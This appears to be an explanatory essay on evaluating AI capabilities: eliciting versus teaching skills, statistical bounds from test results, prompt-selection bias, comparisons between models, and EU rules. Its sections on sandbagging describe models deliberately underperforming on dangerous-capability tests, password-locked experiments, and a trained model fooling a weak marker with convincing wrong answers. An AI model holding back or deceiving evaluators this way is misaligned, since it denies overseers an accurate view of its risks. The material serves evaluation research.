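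With 1,024 attempts, the base model in this example would have a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, and the training would seem to have created a new capability. With a million attempts, the chance would be 63%, and the same training would seem to have sharpened an old one. Yue and colleagues defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic. These limits are sensible, but under them "beyond the base model" means beyond what the base model could do within about a thousand attempts. There is good evidence that most of the gain was sharpening for models of up to 32 billion weights trained by 2025 methods, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

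### Prompts and scaffolds that supply the solution

A prompt can teach a model something even though it changes no weights, so not everything a model does in response to a prompt comes from the model. Suppose model A needs only the instruction "Answer with a single letter" to do well on a chemistry test, while model B does well only if the tester pastes a chemistry textbook into the prompt. B would then be showing that it can find and apply what it has just read, which is a real capability but different from already knowing chemistry.

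The length of a prompt gives a rough upper limit on how much information it supplies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 20-token instruction carries at most 332 bits and a 200,000-token textbook about 3.3 million. This limit is loose because the model could have predicted much of the textbook, and many bits of a prompt may be irrelevant to the task. A better measure, similar to EDL, would count only the surprising parts that make answers to new questions more predictable.

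When the prompt is written matters as well as its length, since even a prompt as short as "Output 57" can contain the whole answer. If the tester finalizes the prompt before someone else draws new questions, the prompt can't contain the answers to those questions, though it can still contain facts and methods.

The same problem is harder to see with a scaffold, because the help may be spread across a program. Suppose a scaffold for planning chemical syntheses divides each task into ten steps, specifies which database to search at each one, and rejects results that violate known rules. The model only has to supply what the scaffold leaves out, so the system's success would not show that the model can plan a synthesis.

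Swapping the model or the scaffold can show how much each contributes to the score. For example, a strong model might score 80% with a detailed scaffold and 20% with a plain one that only passes messages and runs tools, while a much weaker model scores 75% and 5%. The detailed scaffold then adds 60 to 70 points, and the stronger model adds only 5 to 15. If the weaker model had scored 10% with the detailed scaffold, we would say instead that the strong model contributes something essential that the plain scaffold failed to bring out.

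Testing a harness on new tasks provides another check. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that helped Opus 4.6 so much on one game did not help it on another, as we would expect if the harness contained part of the first game's solution. But a harness could fail to transfer for other reasons, for example because the second game needs a skill that the model lacks.

The source of the plan also matters. If the scaffold asks the model to write a plan and then follows it, the scaffold has only elicited the model's own planning. If a person wrote the plan, a tester can replace it with one that the model wrote before seeing the test tasks. If the score does not drop, the human plan was probably unnecessary.

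### Where the boundary lies

Eliciting and teaching are clearly different at the extremes, but many real tasks involve both. Suppose a third model, C, has learned 90% of the chemistry facts but, like A, has not learned that it should answer the questions. It needs about 50 bits to learn what the tester wants and 20,000 more to learn the missing facts.

A tester could not tell from the shape of its learning curve which kind of case this is. In the toy model, C's EDL per question falls until the training set reaches about 7,000 questions, as it does in eliciting, and then rises until about 179,000, as it does in teaching. A tester who stopped at 5,000 would see only the fall and could easily conclude that there was nothing left to teach.

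So the difference is one of degree, and whether a capability counts as already present depends on how much help we allow. We can state this limit by adding fine-tuning to the stated set of regimes, capping the information it may supply, and finding the best score within that cap. We also have to state the training method, since EDL depends on it. With a limit of 100 bits, A can do the chemistry test and B can't, while C gets to about 90% of the facts. With 200,000 bits, all three succeed.

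## What test results can bound, including when a model holds back

A tester can't measure a model's best-regime capability directly, because even with a cap on how much help the model may get, there are far more regimes than anyone can try. The tester may still be able to set a lower or upper bound on it, but the upper bound is much harder to justify.

### Success sets a floor

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the stated set of regimes and $T$ the ones the tester has tried. The highest success rate in part of a set can't exceed the highest in the whole set:

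$$\max_{R \in T} V(M, Q, R) \le \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} V(M, Q, R)$$

The right-hand side is the model's best-regime capability. If the model's success rate is 70% under one regime, its best-regime capability is at least 70%, however badly it does under the others. If its success rate is 5% under every regime in $T$, its best-regime capability is at least 5% and might be 100%. A ceiling requires an assumption about the regimes that the tester left out:

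$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} V(M, Q, R) \le \max_{R \in T} V(M, Q, R) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the most that an untried regime could add. The test results don't determine it.

Testers have to allow for luck even when setting the floor, because they see scores rather than underlying success rates. If a model solves a task once in 20 attempts, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only about 0.26%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model succeeded by exploiting a bug in the marker or memorising the answers, the floor applies to a different skill from the one being tested.

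The floor also covers only tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that a model that gets 60% of a set of security questions right should do about as well on more questions from the same set. Real tasks don't come from standard sets, and a model might do better or worse on them.

In their main example of a false ceiling, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory bugs. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The model is old, but the example still shows how large $\delta$ may need to be. Treating 5% as a ceiling would have required a $\delta$ of at least 66 percentage points.

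### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose a model fails at a task in 60 independent attempts under the same test conditions. If its success rate is $p$, the chance of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate under those conditions is below about 5%. For $n$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

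This ceiling applies only to the conditions the tester used. Another prompt might have a success rate of 90%, and the 60 failures are evidence against that only if the tester has some reason to think the two prompts work similarly. The ceiling also depends on the runs being independent. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so 60 runs provide little more evidence than one.

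A success rate of 5% may also be unacceptably high. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To establish that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

If the 60 attempts are instead made on 60 different tasks drawn at random from a large set, the 5% applies to the average over the set, so the model might still succeed every time on one task in 25.

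### Choosing the best of 50 prompts

Testers who look for the best regime face a different error. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 questions and reports the highest score. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, and the model would get 50% right with any of them in the long run. Each score has a standard error $\sigma$ of 5 points, so some will be well above 50% by luck, and the tester will pick one of those. If the errors are independent, the best of $K$ scores averages

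$$\text{expected best score} = \mu + \kappa_K\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true success rate and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The winning prompt's score therefore averages about 61%, although its success rate is 50%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

The errors are often correlated because the prompts are tested on the same questions. An easy batch of questions raises all 50 scores, which doesn't increase the winner's lead over the others. If half of the error variance is common to all the prompts, the winner's score averages about 58%.

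Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true success rates and the independent errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will score about 66% on average but have a true success rate of about 58%, so half of its lead is luck. The search was worthwhile, but the tester can't report 66% as the prompt's true success rate.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the program tried four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current version. When the program used the same 16 questions in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Large public leaderboards have less of this error. *SOTA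 or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated one leading score by 0.9 points and corrects it to 78.3%.

The remedy is to test the winning prompt again on fresh questions. This is necessary even though the search doesn't change the model's weights. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the bias comes from the tester's choice of prompt rather than from anything the model learned. To get more out of a limited supply of questions, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split them into two parts. They use one part to weight a fixed shortlist of prompts and the other to score the result, then average over the splits.

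A fresh score still has ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the model gets 61 of 100 fresh questions right with the winning prompt, the 95% lower bound on its success rate with that prompt is about 53%. This is also a valid lower bound on the model's best-regime capability, which may be higher because the tester could have picked the wrong one of the 50 prompts or missed a better one.

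### Whether failure can set a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They say testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and that later scaffolds or further training may let the model succeed at tasks it failed. A model that has most of the skills for a task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt.

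By contrast, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes an upper bound part of the definition of a capability evaluation. Redwood says the evaluation should produce a number that a model's score on some measure of harm will not exceed in a particular deployment. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound, because a lower bound only shows that the harm could be at least that bad.

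Redwood's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a test task that resembles the harmful one.
3. Elicit the model's performance on the test task.
4. Extrapolate from the test to the deployment.

In the third step, the developer replaces the real users and the real model with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous. Redwood lists the assumptions this requires and calls whether elicitation succeeds "a messy empirical question".

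The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart are mostly concerned with any method that anyone might ever invent, so their $\mathcal{R}$ has no limit, whereas Redwood's ceiling applies to one deployment under fixed conditions. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures alone never establish a ceiling. They also say that a failure is not by itself strong evidence that a capability is absent, but that depends on how hard the testers tried. Failure after a few minutes with one prompt is weak evidence, while failure after months of work by people who have often improved similar models is much stronger.

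So the useful question is how well a tester can justify a particular $\delta$.

### Searching until nothing helps

Testers can keep looking for better regimes until the search is no longer worth the effort. METR's 2024 guidelines include an early stopping rule of this kind. Testers first work on practice tasks, where they must fix every spurious (easily fixed) failure. They must then either deal with all the other major kinds of failure, or deal with the five most important and find that new kinds are appearing. They run the real test only after this, on separate tasks. Using separate tasks also guards against the winner's curse.

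METR also asked testers to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to do so, which is a good check because it could prove the declaration false. The number five is arbitrary, and METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

AISI has since standardised its own elicitation experiments with a checklist. Its researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. AISI introduced the reporting of failures to avoid duplicated effort, but outsiders also need this record to judge how wide the search was. Under the checklist, researchers should also try every prompting technique that could help, which is hard to use as a stopping rule because nobody has a complete list.

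A run of failed ideas is weaker evidence than it feels. If each new idea has a 5% chance of greatly improving the score, ten in a row will fail about 60% of the time. Even a random sample of regimes can miss the best one. Suppose six settings with five options each give 15,625 possible regimes, and a tester draws 60 at random and finds that the model's success rate is below 50% under all of them. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 50% under at least 95% of the possible regimes. But about 760 regimes could still be exceptions, and best-regime capability depends on the single best regime, which could be one of them.

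In practice, testers choose regimes that they expect to work, which is a better way to find the maximum. But the calculation then no longer applies, so the justification for stopping depends on their judgement.

### Extrapolating from effort

If a tester records the score at several levels of effort, the shape of the curve may indicate how much more effort would add. The table gives two made-up examples:

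| Tokens per task | Steady gains | Shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 2 million | 26% | 26% |
| 4 million | 32% | 29% |
| 8 million | 38% | 30.5% |
| 64 million | 56% | 31.8% |

In the middle column, each doubling adds 6 points. In the right-hand column, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the score will never pass 32%. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens can't tell the curves apart. At 4 million they differ by only 3 points, which is less than the standard error of a test with 100 tasks.

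AISI's hacking experiments looked like the middle column, with scores still rising at the largest budget. A curve like that gives no upper limit on scores, but testers can use it to forecast the score at any given budget. That may be enough if they know how much attackers can spend.

The forecast holds only if everything except the budget stays the same. The scaffold that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% moved it to a different curve, and using more tokens in the old scaffold might never have revealed that curve. Extrapolation can therefore support a $\delta$ for a larger budget with the same methods, but not for new methods.

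### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can allow for new methods by requiring the best score to be well below the level that would cause concern. If that level is 50% and the best retested score is 20%, the margin leaves room for a $\delta$ of up to 30 points.

Past improvements are a rough guide to how large the margin should be. AISI puts the gain from elicitation techniques at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. If a benchmark score rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that gain would be about 14 to 26 points, which the developer's 30-point margin would cover.

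This calculation could be too high or too low. If the testers already used most of the known techniques, adding the full 26 points would count some of the benefit twice. But a range of typical gains doesn't include the worst case. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 66 points would have been more than twice the developer's margin.

### Limiting the claim to realistic users

A tester can also restrict $\mathcal{R}$ to what certain people could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this as a partial exception to their argument. For misuse by people, testers need to consider only what people can get the model to do, so they could in principle set a ceiling on that if they are better at drawing out the model's capabilities than any attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of that standard.

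Redwood gives the example of a *red team* (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. This team is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. It is not stronger than everyone who works on open models, but lone attackers can use only the work those people publish, and the red team can use it too.

A large number of users can still find a prompt that a skilled test team misses. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a certain effective prompt. A team that makes 500 such attempts has about a 0.5% chance of finding it, while a million users making one attempt each will almost certainly find it and may share it.

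*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows where this assumption enters a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Such an argument might start with the claim that a model can't enable a technical non-expert to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The template replaces this with the claim that the model fails a set of test tasks, and adds a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions are representative, so critics know which statement to challenge. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds to arguments of this type the premises that fine-tuning reliably brings out the capability and that the red team is about as good as the users at finding dangerous strategies.

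The ceiling becomes outdated as public methods improve. Redwood recommends repeating the tests periodically, which works as long as the developer keeps control of the model and can respond to a worse result. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't withdraw the model when the ceiling turns out to be too low.

### When the model holds back

All these arguments depend on the model trying. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that tests for dangerous capabilities assume that the model is doing its best. A model is *sandbagging* if it strategically does worse on a test than it could. Redwood compares this to a clever prisoner who doesn't try very hard when the warden asks him to attempt an escape to show how clever he is.

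Sandbagging weakens the inference from failure to inability, and more testing of the same kind can't fix that. It doesn't affect the lower bound that successes set on a model's capability, because a model can't succeed at a task by holding back.

Suppose a capable model that tries has a 50% chance of failing under each test regime, independently of the others. It will fail under all of ten regimes once in 1,024 cases. If a model without the capability always fails, ten failures multiply the odds against the capability by about a thousand. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable model would hold back every time. The chance that a capable model fails under all ten regimes is then about 5.1%, so ten failures multiply the odds by slightly less than 20. Adding more regimes cannot raise that factor above 20.

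The usual ways of choosing the margin $\delta$ also fail when a model holds back. The search ends early because nothing raises the score, the effort curve is flat, and a margin based on models that don't hold back may be much too small.

To look for signs that a model is holding back, Redwood suggests checking whether the model's scores fall below the trend for similar models, or whether it fails easy problems while solving harder ones of the same type. But either pattern may have another cause, and many skills have no reliable trend to compare with.

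Another sign of holding back is a score below chance, which psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options will get about 25 right. A score of 10 is so unlikely by chance that the person probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models that were told to do badly, and didn't find it. So a model that scores near chance may still know the answers.

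*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a test that adds increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights, so the tester needs access to them. Ordinary models got worse, while sandbagging models often improved considerably before stronger noise made them worse. An improvement is useful evidence of hidden capability because random noise contains no information about the task.

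### Experiments with a known hidden capability

When a real model fails a task, researchers can't be certain whether it could have succeeded, so they can't check whether an elicitation method brought out everything the model can do. To test these methods, they build models whose hidden capability they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to try to match the scores the models got with it. The tasks were programming problems, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

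On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but often well short of the target, however many examples they saw.

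Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether each answer was right or wrong. It recovered most of the performance in programming and code criticism. In mathematics, when the locked model started from the weakest imitation, it almost never produced a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce.

In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues made the exercise harder by adding a second kind of locked model that resists elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds, but *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. They therefore recommend fine-tuning as the first choice whenever testers can do it. They also found some benefit from combining techniques, which matters to testers without access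 to the weights.

Unlike those two experiments, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included people who were trying to defeat the testers. A red team prepared five versions of Llama models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to work out which ones they were. With 160 person-hours but no permission to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. When it was allowed to train the models, it still classified only two correctly.

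Elicitation worked much better than detection. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were already doing their best, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had held back.

A large improvement after one demonstration indicates that the model mostly had the capability already, whether it had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the answer format. Which of these happened hardly matters to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, but it does matter for deciding whether to trust the model on other tests.

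The demonstrations need to cover tasks on which the model is holding back. Taylor and colleagues could not recover the hidden ability by training on tasks where the models were already doing their best. Greenblatt and colleagues found much the same, although training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when those had different passwords.

### When testers can't supply good demonstrations

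Fine-tuning is least reliable for skills that exceed the testers' own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples they don't have, such as examples of a kind of software flaw that no person has discovered. Redwood adds that training a model to copy people may make it worse if it has a better method of its own. For example, Redwood reports that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

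*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether weaker supervisors can still bring out a model's best work. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...*, the experimenters trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to underperform on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. They then tried to undo this using GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, plus ten answers they knew were correct.

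Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak marker. Fine-tuning on Llama's answers recovered only 40% of the hidden performance in mathematics. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% across the subjects, even with Llama as supervisor. Fine-tuning on just the ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%, which suggests that a few reliable examples are worth a lot of effort.

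The combined method worked much less well when the model could distinguish training from use. With Llama as supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs good work from the model after training. It is less serious for estimating capability, because good answers during training already give a lower bound on what the model can do, provided someone can verify them.

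### Whether artificial locks resemble real ones

These results are encouraging if password-locking a model closely imitates how a real model would hold back. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it does. A password is a simple switch, while natural underperformance might depend on the situation in complicated ways. They also trained most of their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. A real model might never show enough of a hidden skill for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

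They tested part of this worry on a toy task in which small networks applied a sequence of simple functions to some digits. Some networks learned the whole task before being locked, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same degree, but that was still a small number. So the lock doesn't seem to be weak merely because they added it late, at least in networks of this size.

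Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides for itself to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning, which their trained models had no need to do. But it might also adapt to attempts to draw out its full ability, which a trained habit can't do. All these experiments also used fairly short tasks, and a long software project has many more points where a deliberate mistake would look like an honest one.

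In a talk titled *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers on the password experiments called the results a slight update against sandbagging being a big problem. "Slight" seems right, because success on a locked model shows only that a method can beat that lock, while failure reveals a weakness in the method. For short tasks with answers that people can check, there is now good reason to expect fine-tuning to recover most of what a model withholds. There is much less evidence to support an upper limit on what a model can do on long tasks, or with skills that nobody can demonstrate.

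## Choosing a regime for the question being asked

A developer worried about misuse needs to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. A company buying a coding assistant needs to know how well the model will work for its own staff, and a test that pushes the model as hard as possible would give it the wrong answer.

Suppose a model, X, has to find a security flaw in a program's source code and write an input that exploits it. The table gives invented results for four questions about X and this task.

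| Question | Regime | X's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is X better than its rival, Y? | Same prompt, harness and token limit for both, one attempt | 30% (Y: 26%) |
| How will X do in a code-checking product? | The product's own settings, with requests as users write them | 22% |
| What could a determined attacker get from X? | Best prompt and tools found, 20 attempts, 50 million tokens | 64% |
| What could an attacker get from it in a year? | The attacker's regime, adjusted for better tools | about 79% |

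All four figures could be right, each for a different question. Anyone who uses one to answer another question will be wrong, and the consequences depend on whether the figure is too high or too low.

### Ordinary use, misuse and next year's tools

To predict how the product will do, the tester should fix whatever the product fixes, such as the harness and the token limit, and vary what users vary. The result is an average over regimes:

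$$V_{\text{use}} = \sum_R p(R)\,V(M, Q, R)$$

Here $p(R)$ is the share of requests that arrive under regime $R$, and $V(M, Q, R)$ is the model's success rate under that regime. Suppose 70% of users write only "Check this file", and X finds 16% of the flaws for them. The other 30% explain what the program is for, and X finds 36%. The weighted average is 22%. A tester who substituted a better prompt would get a higher figure, which would be wrong unless the company planned to put that prompt in the product.

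Overestimating X is usually the worse mistake here. If a company's code contains 50 flaws, X will find about 11 and miss 39. A manager who relied on the attacker's figure of 64% would expect it to miss only 18, and might cut back on human review.

The marking rule matters too, because most of the files that users check will have no flaw. If one file in a hundred has a flaw, a tool that always reports "no flaw" is right 99% of the time. Jo and Wilson make the same point about software that detects a rare disease, where accuracy is often misleading. The tester should therefore count missed flaws and false alarms separately.

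An attacker will rewrite the prompt, add a debugger and try again after a failure. The tester should put as much effort into prompts, tools and repeated attempts as attackers could, and hold fixed only what attackers can't change. If attackers can reach X only through its developer's servers, they can't alter its weights without the developer's help. If the weights are public, the test should include fine-tuning. The tester can reasonably count a task as solved when any of 20 attempts succeeds, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works. AISI describes this kind of work as evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

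Underestimating X is the worse error in this case, since the developer might release X without enough safeguards. But overestimating X might lead the developer to withhold a tool that would help people repair their software. This could happen if an expert spent a month writing the tester's scaffold, because the result may then greatly exaggerate what a beginner could do.

The question about next year is harder because the tools don't exist yet. One way to estimate their effect is to test a year-old model twice, with the best tools from its release and with today's. If its success rate rises from 40% to 58%, the gain is 0.73 in log-odds, the scale on which the effects of model and regime may add. Adding the same gain to X's 64% gives about 79%. This estimate depends on one older model and assumes that the coming year will resemble the last, so a tester should repeat it with several models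 and report the range.

The forecast matters most to a developer that plans to publish the weights, because it can't restrict X later if the tools improve faster than expected.

### The same conditions for all, or the best for each

Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison between two models fair. Percy Liang and colleagues, who introduced the HELM benchmark in 2022, gave every model the same prompts and avoided "model-specific incantations". They accepted that other prompts would produce better results and might change the ranking.

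Liang and colleagues defended uniform conditions by treating prompts as part of users' behaviour. A company with 300 prompts written for its old model may want to know what will happen if it replaces the model and keeps the prompts. Testing both models under the same conditions answers that question directly. It also makes results easy to repeat and prevents testers from favouring one model. Liang and colleagues hoped that future models would respond to prompts in similar enough ways for the problem to fade.

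Harding and Sharadin think evaluators should test each model under the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is really attempting the task. People compare models because their architectures and training differ, and such models are unlikely to all be equally suited to one prompt. Identical conditions can therefore hold one model back more than another. Firestone makes a similar argument about comparisons between species. Harding and Sharadin answer the point about users by saying that what people can do with a model is a separate matter from what the model can do.

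They are right that these are separate matters, but HELM's question is still a reasonable one. The company with 300 old prompts should look at results under shared conditions, while a company building a new product, with time to write prompts for whichever model it chooses, should look at each model's best results.

Uniform conditions also make sense when a developer compares hundreds of versions of its own model, because the versions probably respond to the prompt similarly and speed matters. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools of this kind, for which a rough and simple score is enough. They don't object to this use, but note that it still relies on assumptions about which differences are noise. Reusing the score to make a public claim about progress is where problems begin.

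Giving each model its best conditions creates a different problem, because the result depends on how hard someone searches for those conditions. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and each model's success rate varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points. X's developer tries 50 prompts on X and four on Y. If it correctly identifies the best prompt for each, X's will be about 11 points above average and Y's about 5, so X will appear to lead by 6 points. Retesting on fresh questions won't remove this lead, because X's chosen prompt really is better than Y's.

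An equal *elicitation budget* is a sensible compromise. The testers allow the same amount of searching for each model, choose the winning setup by the same rule, and then test both models on new tasks. It helps to report results at several levels of effort, as in these invented figures:

| Prompts tried per model | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 37% | 38% |
| 50 | 41% | 52% |

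X is the better choice for someone who won't adapt the prompt, and Y is better for someone who will. If one model led in every row, the choice of budget would hardly matter. ARC Prize made a similar comparison for memory by publishing GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses.

Testers comparing X and Y still have to decide what to make equal. If Y costs a quarter as much per token, an equal budget in dollars gives it four times as many tokens as X. An equal budget in working hours favours whichever model the testers already know well. One remedy is to let each developer prepare its own model within a stated limit, then have an independent group run both on tasks that neither developer has seen. A more experienced developer would still have an advantage, but readers would know that a motivated team had prepared each model.

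### Comparisons with people

The same dispute arises when comparing a model with a person. Strictly uniform conditions are impossible in that case, because a person has no token limit and a model doesn't get tired or need a practice session.

Suppose professional reviewers find 45% of the flaws in the same programs when they have a day for each. X finds 64% in the attacker's regime and 22% in the product, so it would be accurate to say either that X beats professionals or that it does about half as well. If the question is whether the product could replace the reviewers, its 22% should be compared with what they find using their usual tools, time and access to colleagues. If the question is whether X gives attackers something that skilled people can't, X and the people should both be tested under their best conditions.

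Cost is sometimes a useful common measure. If a day of a reviewer's time costs $480 and one attempt by X costs $12, the same money buys 40 attempts. But someone may have to read 40 reports to find the right one, and X's cost should include that time.

The choice of people matters as much as their conditions. "Human level" could refer to beginners, working professionals or the best specialist in the world. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published evaluations, treats a rigorous comparison with people as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting many claims about professional tasks. A well-chosen group of reviewers doesn't help if the paper never specifies how the model was run.

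### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them a year later.

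The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Its Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the appendix as requiring providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and how the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning and changing computing budgets, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

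This covers two of the four questions about X, and one test is unlikely to answer both. A provider that reported only the attacker's 64% would have a poor estimate of risks from ordinary use, such as X missing flaws that a company relies on it to catch, while one that reported only the 22% would badly underestimate misuse. The natural way to satisfy both parts is to test X under two regimes and report the results separately.

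The standard also rises over time. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) acknowledges in a recital that providers will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception could help a provider whose model is a smaller version of one that has already passed demanding tests, but it is less useful to a provider whose only evidence is that the model failed a simple test.

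Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect a model against theft, but exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. To claim the exemption safely, a provider needs an upper bound on its own model's capabilities but only a lower bound on the public model's. If it gave both the same quick test, its own model might look inferior only because it responded badly to the prompt, and the provider could then leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

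Company practice mostly follows the attacker's regime. The Future of Life Institute compares the elicitation methods that eight developers report for models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The practices it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A beginner might be unable to tell which of five laboratory procedures would work, so pass@5 may overstate the help a beginner would get, but for this question overstating it is safer than understating it.

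A safety framework on METR's website (2025), with some passages marked as derived from the Code, similarly calls for suitable safety margins and for state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating models. It also provides for lighter tests at some points in development and full evaluations at others. This saves effort, but the lighter-test score that triggers a full evaluation must be low enough to allow for how much full elicitation could raise the result.

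Outsiders may not see which regime a provider used. Under the *Code of Practice*, providers send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries of it "as necessary".

### How often papers disclose the regime

To count how often academic papers describe the regime, Gringras and Salahshoor searched the research database OpenAlex for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their criteria for evaluating a named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law, education or programming.

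They first measured how far behind the tested models were. For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

The size of the median gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that give a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Some papers name the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. Interpreting the name according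 to the paper's date reduces the overall median to 9.01. So the typical paper tests a model behind the best available, but it may well be less than a generation behind.

The figures on disclosure don't depend on those assumptions. They come from the papers whose full text was available, and each percentage covers only papers to which the item applies:

| Item | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
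| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

The 21.2% is 111 of 524 articles on models that can reason before answering. In abstracts, the share was 2.2%, yet 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary medical study that tested only GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning, tools or web search, but whose abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis.

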